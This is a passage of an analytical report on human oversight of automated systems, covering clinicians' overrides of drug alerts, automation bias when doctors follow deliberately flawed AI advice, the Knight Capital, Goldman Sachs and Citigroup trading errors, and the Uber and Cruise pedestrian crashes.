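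| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Overrides studied | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 1,806 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 303 | 0 | 30.8 |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Old age | 2.3% | 21 | 0 | 11.1 |

The overall figures of 16.5 and 2.74 are the simple averages of the last two columns. They give 21 overrides of old-age alerts the same weight as 1,806 overrides of interaction alerts, so they don't describe a typical override. The ratio between them is more robust, at about six to one overall and nearly the same for interaction alerts alone.

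This association doesn't prove that the inappropriate overrides caused the harm. Reviewers classed 52 of the 56 events as only possibly due to the drug, since patients in intensive care can deteriorate for many other reasons. Confusion, for example, can come from a sedative or from the illness itself.

The patients may also have differed from the start. The most common event, with 36 cases, was a long QTc interval, a sign on a heart tracing that the heart recovers slowly between beats, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an event, and the pharmacists considered the patient's earlier reading when they judged the override. A patient whose reading was already high may therefore have been more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor prescribed. The researchers adjusted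 for age, sex and an organ failure score, but this would not fully remove the difference.

The one life-threatening event illustrates the difficulty. A doctor overrode an alert about trazodone, an antidepressant, for a patient who was also taking two other drugs that contributed to the risk. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. But the patient's QTc interval had been 535 milliseconds on admission, before the doctor ordered trazodone.

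Wong and colleagues also compared overrides with other overrides, not with similar cases in which the doctor obeyed the alert. Obeying can itself cause harm if the patient then gets a worse drug or none, as in Philadelphia.

Blocking every alert would be a crude way to prevent any harm that inappropriate overrides cause. If the overrides in the study were typical, clinicians dismissed 885 of every 1,000 alerts, 722 appropriately and 163 inappropriately. Hard stops would prevent the 163 inappropriate overrides but also obstruct the 722 appropriate ones. These figures are rough because the researchers studied only selected kinds of alert.

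The old-age alerts look better suited to a hard stop, since the reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides inappropriate. But clinicians already followed nearly all of these alerts, so a block would change little. A block could help more with the outpatient kidney alerts. If the reviewed sample was typical, prescribers dismissed about 23 of every 100 appropriately and 55 inappropriately. A block that prescribers could easily pass by giving a reason might prevent many of the 55 inappropriate dismissals without delaying the other patients much.

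### When AI gives the advice

An alert checks a decision that a doctor has already made. An AI system that suggests a diagnosis gives its advice before the doctor decides, so the doctor's veto is the safeguard against its mistakes. Digital Health Insights cites American Medical Association figures that more than 80% of doctors use AI and 17% use it for diagnosis. Researchers test how well the veto works by giving doctors wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

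In an experiment in 2022 and 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians in the United States nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some cases came with predictions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living, and fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased predictions.

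About half the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations showed when a model relied on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. When predictions were biased, clinicians' accuracy was only 63.9% with explanations, compared with 61.7% without. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

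Those models only made predictions, whereas a chatbot can also give reasons for its answer. In 2025 a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

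Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given errors. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so training and free choice did not protect doctors from the planted errors.

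The trial's results do not give the share of errors that doctors caught, but we can use them to estimate roughly how much the errors reduced doctors' accuracy. The second group's score averages three flawed cases with three sound ones. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the sound cases, their leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), a drop of almost 29 points. Some of the correct answers will have come from doctors who never looked at the AI's recommendation. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, as it was in Jabbour's experiment.

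### How often doctors reject a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) directly measured how often physicians reject wrong advice. With help from a language model, 46 physicians raised their accuracy on clinical questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted 92% of wrong advice when it came without a citation that supported it, but only 35% when it came with one. In Srivastava and Sah's equation, this means the probability that a failure gets past the human check rose from 8% to 65%.

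Citations also led the physicians to adopt 77% of correct advice instead of 34%. The physicians seem to have become more willing to accept advice in general, not better at telling good advice from bad. When the physician and the model disagree and one of them is right, a citation raises the chance of a correct decision by 43 percentage points if the model is right and lowers it by 57 if the model is wrong. It therefore helps overall only if the model is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. Participants rated the sources themselves, so part of the effect may run the other way, with people who were already convinced by an answer being more ready to see support for it.

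Specialists reading images differ just as widely. In the mammography experiment described earlier, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

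Pathologists did far better than mammogram readers in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and none of these errors were planted. Only 12 readings, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. This difference is a reason not to apply any single rate of caught errors to medicine as a whole.

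*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) looked at time pressure, which matters on a busy ward. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%, while correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29. The rate of harmful switches stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with correct advice, so it is not the share of AI errors that the experts missed.

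*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, found that doctors corrected more of a language model's errors when its diagnosis came with the reasoning behind it. This conflicts with Jabbour's result, possibly because doctors can check a written argument against the case step by step, whereas a highlighted area on an X-ray shows only which part of the image the model relied on.

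Another approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. The title of a 2025 study states the benefit and the drawback: *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. A false negative here is a condition the clinician misses.

### Wrong answers and injured patients

None of these experiments with AI advice measured injury to patients. They scored diagnoses, ratings or estimates, and the lung pathology trial counted a wrong reading as "harm". *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which includes a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, comes closer because it grades how severe the harm from a recommendation could be, but it does not measure what happened to patients.

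This gap exists because researchers cannot ethically plant errors in the advice doctors use to treat real patients. A wrong diagnosis on paper could overstate the danger, because a later test or a colleague may reveal the mistake before treatment does any damage. It could also understate the danger, because a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it. An editorial on Jabbour's study also warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably compound errors from automation bias.

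## Electronic trading errors: Knight Capital, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup

Trading errors, unlike the experiments with wrong medical advice, produce losses in dollars and often a record of when the faulty trading started and stopped. Different kinds of intervention limited the losses in the three errors compared here.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
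| Error | Old code kept sending orders that were already complete | Software sent options orders at $1 | Trader typed a dollar value into the quantity box |
| Duration of faulty trading | About 45 minutes | Minutes after the market opened | About 14 minutes |
| Amount traded | 397 million shares | About 1.5 million options contracts | $1.4 billion of shares |
| What limited the loss | Staff eventually stopped the orders | Exchanges cancelled or repriced many trades | Automatic blocks, a slow selling schedule and the trader's cancellation |
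| Loss | More than $460 million | $38 million | $48 million |

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its error is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

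Knight's order router, called SMARS, split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. Until 2003 Knight used a router function called Power Peg, which had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight left the unused code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

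In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. When the programme began on 1 August, flagged orders ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

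The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight's system sent staff the first of 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had followed one up, they might have fixed the server before it made any faulty trades.

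When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The risk-monitoring software did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one had come from.

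Knight noticed the symptom almost immediately and spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. It had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology staff investigated while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Reverting to the previous version is a common response to trouble after an update, but here that version included Power Peg, so flagged orders now triggered it on those servers too.

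Knight's staff, like the operators at Three Mile Island, acted on a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, because a router that sends no orders is close to a safe state. Some customers' orders would have gone unfilled and Knight would still have held its existing positions, but it would have taken on no new ones, and staff could then have looked for the cause without a deadline.

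By the time the orders stopped, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight first publicly estimated its loss at $440 million, a figure many later accounts use, but the SEC puts it at more than $460 million.

### What a halt at five minutes would have saved

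Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or about $9.8 million a minute. In the severity formula, with a constant rate of loss, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. A stop linked to the account's $2 million limit could have come much sooner, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute and would have passed that limit in under a second. Even if the stop had then taken ten seconds to work, the loss at the average rate would have been about $1.6 million.

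The loss probably grew faster as time went on, though, because it depended on both the size of the positions and how far prices had moved against Knight by the time it closed them. A firm that keeps buying the same share owns more of it and also pushes its price further above what the firm can later sell it for. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. If the positions and the percentage lost on them both grew in proportion to time, the loss grew with the square of time. Halting after five minutes, a ninth of the 45, would then have cost one eighty-first of the total, or about $5.4 million. The failed fix also made the later minutes more expensive than the earlier ones.

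The early minutes may have been worse than the later ones. According to the SEC, Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, so the eighth server may have been trading at full speed from the first minute. A halt at five minutes would also have left Knight with positions still to close, and their price could have moved either way. The $49 million figure is only a rough guide, because the SEC's order has no minute-by-minute record of the positions.

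Srivastava and Sah arrive at $74 million. They imagine Knight with kill switches that halt trading at five minutes and with people who must approve unusual orders, and they multiply the three terms of their equation:

0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million ≈ $74 million

The $500 million is their estimate of the most that Knight could have lost. The 0.15 is their assumed probability that a failure leads to harm under this stricter oversight. They justify it only by arguing that the probability should fall as automation falls, which does not establish how far it should fall. With 0.1 the answer would be $49 million, and with 0.3 it would be $147 million.

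They calculate the 0.98 probability that a software release fails, P(F), by setting Knight's $440 million loss in the accident equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million. But the loss from one accident is not an average loss, and a single failed release cannot show how often releases fail. If 98% of Knight's releases had failed like this, it would have gone out of business long before 2012. The same method also gives an impossible probability of 1.02 when used with the SEC's loss figure of $460 million.

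This problem barely affects the $74 million figure, because P(F) is 1 for a failure that has already happened, which raises the figure only to $75 million. It does undermine their other scenario, in which better testing cuts P(F) from 0.98 to 0.1 and the expected loss falls to $45 million. Most of that saving comes from the assumption that nearly every release fails.

The $49 million and $74 million figures represent different risks. A firm would lose $49 million every time it halted such a fault after five minutes. The $74 million is an average, because the equation keeps severity fixed. About 85% of the time the firm loses nothing, and the rest of the time it loses the full $500 million. Knight's actual loss nearly exhausted its capital, and within a year it had merged with another trading firm, GETCO. It could probably have survived a $49 million loss, but a control that fails about 15%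 of the time could still have ruined it.

### Goldman Sachs: trades undone afterwards

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs had just introduced software for trading options (rights to buy or sell something, usually shares, at a fixed price) with its clients. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* describes a matching engine that tried to pair the firm's own trading interest with customers' orders. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned "contingent" orders, which should have depended on a condition, into live ones and priced them all at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. About 1.5 million contracts had traded within minutes of the opening.

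Unlike Knight's router, Goldman's system had an automatic stop. Circuit breakers blocked outgoing messages when their rate exceeded a limit, but an employee lifted several of these blocks. The SEC found that the staff responsible for the circuit breakers did not fully understand the firm's policies on them. Lifting the blocks was a wrongful override, and it came at the best time to intervene, because Goldman could still have withdrawn unexecuted orders at little cost before the market opened. Goldman also used much looser price checks before the opening than during the day. The SEC found that checks like the daytime ones would have caught thousands of the $1 orders.

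Exchanges then cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million without these changes. On these figures, the changes saved Goldman up to $462 million, or 92% of the potential loss.

Knight got far less help from the exchanges. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by more than 1,000 points, US exchanges set fixed thresholds for cancelling share trades so that traders would know which trades would stand. If an error affected 20 or more stocks, a trade could be cancelled only if its price was at least 30% away from a reference price. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six.

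These rules depend on price, but Knight's main error was in quantity. A $1 price on an option worth much more is an obvious mistake. Knight traded at market prices that its own orders were moving, and most of its trades looked ordinary individually. The SEC counted 75 stocks in which Knight did over a fifth of the trading and the price moved by more than 5%. In about half of those, the move was 10% or less.

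### Who pays when an exchange reverses a trade

Cancelling a mistaken trade reverses the firm's loss by taking away the other side's gain. Suppose a firm sells a dealer an option worth $4 for $1. If the trade stands, the firm loses $3 and the dealer gains $3. If the exchange cancels the trade, both are back where they started. If it adjusts the price to $4, the dealer keeps the option but pays its full value.

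A reversal can leave dealers worse off than before the trade if they have already acted on it. A dealer who buys an option to purchase shares will often sell some of those shares short, to offset the risk that their price falls. If the share price rises by $2 and the exchange then cancels the option purchase, the dealer loses $2 on every share sold short and has no option to make up for it. Adjusting the option's price instead is usually less harmful to a dealer with such a hedge, because the dealer keeps the option.

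For this reason, the $462 million that Goldman may have saved overstates how much reversal reduced overall harm. Most of it was money that other traders would otherwise have gained. Closing a valve on a leaking tank is different, because nobody profits from the naphtha that burns. When a trade stands, the firm that made the error pays for it, though some of the cost can fall on others. The SEC found that Knight's trades gave some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and others better ones.

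If exchanges cancelled more erroneous trades, firms would have less reason to pay for good controls, and traders who could not rely on a trade might hesitate to deal when prices are moving fast. But a loss large enough to bankrupt a broker can hurt customers who had nothing to do with the error. Fixed thresholds make the outcome predictable, but they leave the firm with almost all of the loss from an error like Knight's.

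### Citigroup: hard blocks and soft warnings on the same order

At Citigroup's London subsidiary, a trader made the first mistake, and the software should have caught it. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022 to offset the risk from a client's order, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of share-index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

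The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by their price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading. One, about the order's total value, stated only that the total could not be found for lack of market data. The trader dismissed the soft warnings and then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

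| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

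The hard blocks stopped every stock order they covered, while the soft warnings, on the same order and the same screen, stopped none. This is only one trader on one morning, and a single clear line about a $444 billion order might have worked better than 711 warnings. But the trader also accepted a final box that clearly showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Controls blocked $255 billion of the mistaken order, or 57%, before selling began. The remaining $189 billion was still far more than the market could absorb, and the main European index outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The loss was limited to $48 million largely because the algorithm spread the orders over the rest of the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion, which left time for a person to intervene.

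The staff responsible for intervening did not do so. Within six seconds of the first orders, the system had produced 284 alerts about their size. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. While the market was falling, that desk phoned colleagues and searched the newswires for the cause. A second team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

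The trader found the error partly by luck, at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The desk had sold $800 million more than it held, when it should have held over $1 billion. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. Detecting the error had taken more than ten minutes, and finding the cause and acting on it took about three and a half. If the loss accrued evenly, the delay in detection accounted for about $36 million of the $48 million. At Knight, finding the cause took longer than detection, because staff saw the positions early but did not know what was causing them.

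### Where to put a hard block

The FCA and the PRA criticise the lack of a hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by the time of the error its limit was $4 billion. That limit would have stopped the whole $444 billion. Citigroup added the same limit in London eleven days after the error. Such a block rarely stops a legitimate order, since $4 billion is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. When it does, the trader can usually correct the order or ask for approval. In the Philadelphia hospitals, by contrast, a patient went without treatment until someone worked around the block.

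A block can still do damage if people respond to only part of it. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required buying and selling the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff split the purchase in two and bought 2 million shares before the market closed, but they did not see until afterward that the sale had been rejected. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

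A limit also has to stay tight enough to protect the firm. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 error. The FCA found that the old threshold would have reduced the amount sold. The PRA also found that traders in equity derivatives had changed a size limit in another system 985 times in about a year without the required approval. A hard block that traders can change that easily offers little more protection than a soft warning.

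### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers and dealers who can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. They must have controls designed to prevent duplicate orders, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Each firm must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

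These requirements are mainly for vetoes, and the SEC's case against Knight shows that a person watching a screen does not satisfy them. Knight's monitoring software displayed positions only after the trades had happened and could not stop an order. The SEC suggested a simple control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. On 1 August, the router received 212 orders and sent out millions. The SEC also criticised the lack of guidance for staff on when to disconnect the system, so automatic vetoes did not remove the need for people to be able to stop it.

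Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Goldman paid $7 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders that would exceed its limit. These weaknesses did not contribute to the options error, but a check every half hour would have done little to stop trades that went through within minutes.

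The rule was already in force when both errors happened. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, it listed them and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. The following March its chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than the statement the rule requires.

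Two enforcement cases cannot show how well the rule works, because the orders that controls block rarely become public. They do suggest that cost or technical difficulty was not the main reason controls were missing. Knight already had a control that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed set profit-and-loss limits, and Citigroup already had the relevant block in New York but not elsewhere.

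## Automated cars: the Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise crash in San Francisco

Citigroup's trader had almost 14 minutes to find and cancel a mistaken order, but a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres every second. Companies testing automated cars have relied on two kinds of people to intervene: an operator in the driver's seat, and remote staff who connect to the car's cameras. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at her phone. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Remote staff connected to the car while it was still moving.

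### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system that steered, accelerated and braked on a mapped route. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timings come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
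|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, classifies her as an unknown object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classifies her as a vehicle, then alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the SUV's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | |
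| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The system detected the pedestrian early but took more than four seconds to predict a collision. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

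Uber added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Uber also limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

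These choices affected the speed of the impact. When the system recognised the emergency, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Police found that its brakes could slow it at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. With braking limited to Uber's maximum of 0.71 g, also applied instantly, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase would have raised that to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled this second limit, and the higher limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. These rough calculations suggest that the gradual build-up of braking mattered more than the limit on its maximum force.

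### The emergency braking that Uber disabled

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 versions of how the pedestrian might have moved. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop completely. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research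 centre found in track tests that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should control the brakes in an emergency. The systems did conflict, but Uber could have solved that before relying on a person as the only safeguard.

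### How much time the operator had

The operator had full authority to take over and could do so at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob. Uber told operators to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. But by the time she looked up, she had only about a second left before the crash.

An attentive operator would have had longer to respond. The SUV left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact. Until then, a driver looking round the bend might have missed the pedestrian, but once the road straightened, she was in clear view under the streetlights, 74 metres ahead. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the SUV in time, and estimated that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to detect her and respond. The 1.9-second limit is cautious, because the SUV needed only about 22 metres to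 stop, so it could have travelled for about 2.6 seconds, or 52 metres, before braking.

That is close to the average time drivers take in experiments. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of people taking back control from an automated car and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 40 mph, a car travels 48 metres in that time, and braking to a stop at 0.92 g takes about 18 metres more. The averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road.

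These times don't apply exactly to Tempe. Most participants received a request to take over and knew that the experiment was about automated driving, whereas Uber's system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact. A quick response can also be a poor one, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled 51 experiments and found that drivers took over less well when they had been doing another task, especially one that used the same senses or movements as driving. They found only weak evidence that a shorter warning impaired performance. The extra information that some systems gave drivers during a takeover made no difference.

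Drivers under no pressure may take much longer to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready, which took them about 2 to 26 seconds. A design based on the average would leave many drivers without enough time.

### Who should answer for the crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Uber banned operators from using their phones and had trained them to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks. Watching the road was her main job, and if she had done it, she would probably have prevented the death or at least reduced the force of the impact.

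*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, complicates this judgement. Elish argues that human operators can take the blame for an automated system's failure even though they had limited control over what it did. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The Tempe crash provides evidence for her argument. About five months before it, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber therefore knew that some operators were not watching, and kept a design that depended on their attention. The NTSB listed the company's weak risk assessment and oversight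 as contributing causes, and noted that people are consistently bad at monitoring automation for failures.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome only partly fits Elish's pattern. The operator had more control than someone with a stop button that doesn't work, since she chose to watch the show, but she wasn't responsible for the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the lack of a second operator. Holding her responsible for her own choice is fair, but it doesn't protect pedestrians from other distracted operators.

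Uber's later changes did more to protect them. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and limited tests to 25 mph. A car travels 30 metres during an average takeover at that speed, compared with 53 metres at 44 mph.

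### How carmakers rate a driver's control

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has engineers estimate separately how badly a fault could hurt people and how well a driver could prevent it. They give each hazardous situation three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or ones people may not survive).
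- **Exposure** runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (more than a tenth of driving time, for example).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm). C2 means that at least 90% could avoid it, and C1 at least 99%.

Together the ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with the strictest development requirements at D. If none of the ratings is zero, a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

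Suppose a fault in a lane-keeping system could suddenly steer a car into oncoming traffic at 60 mph. Someone could die (S3), people often drive on such roads (E4), and few drivers could react in time (C3). The total is 10, so the steering system needs ASIL D. If engineers limit the motor's force so that at least 90% of drivers can hold the car in its lane, controllability improves to C2 and the requirement falls to ASIL C. If 99% can, it falls to ASIL B. Severity stays at S3 because the crash would be just as bad for drivers who can't hold the car.

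The standard lets a manufacturer apply less strict requirements on the assumption that drivers will intervene, much as Boeing did with pilots on the 737 MAX. The evidence for a rating can be weak. The standard accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope as support for C2, but if only 85% of all drivers could cope, a group of 20 would still pass about 4% of the time. Drivers who know they are in a test may also react faster than they would in everyday driving.

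ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and neither crash involved one in the usual sense. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures, and investigators found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car. Both systems worked as designed in situations their designs did not handle, a kind of limitation covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448. Under ISO 26262, a driverless car also has nobody inside whose reactions could justify a better controllability rating, although pedestrians and other drivers may still be able to avoid harm.

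### San Francisco: two collisions and a second movement

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the report and the analysis.

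| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | Pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | Robotaxi detects a wheel problem and begins to stop |
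| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

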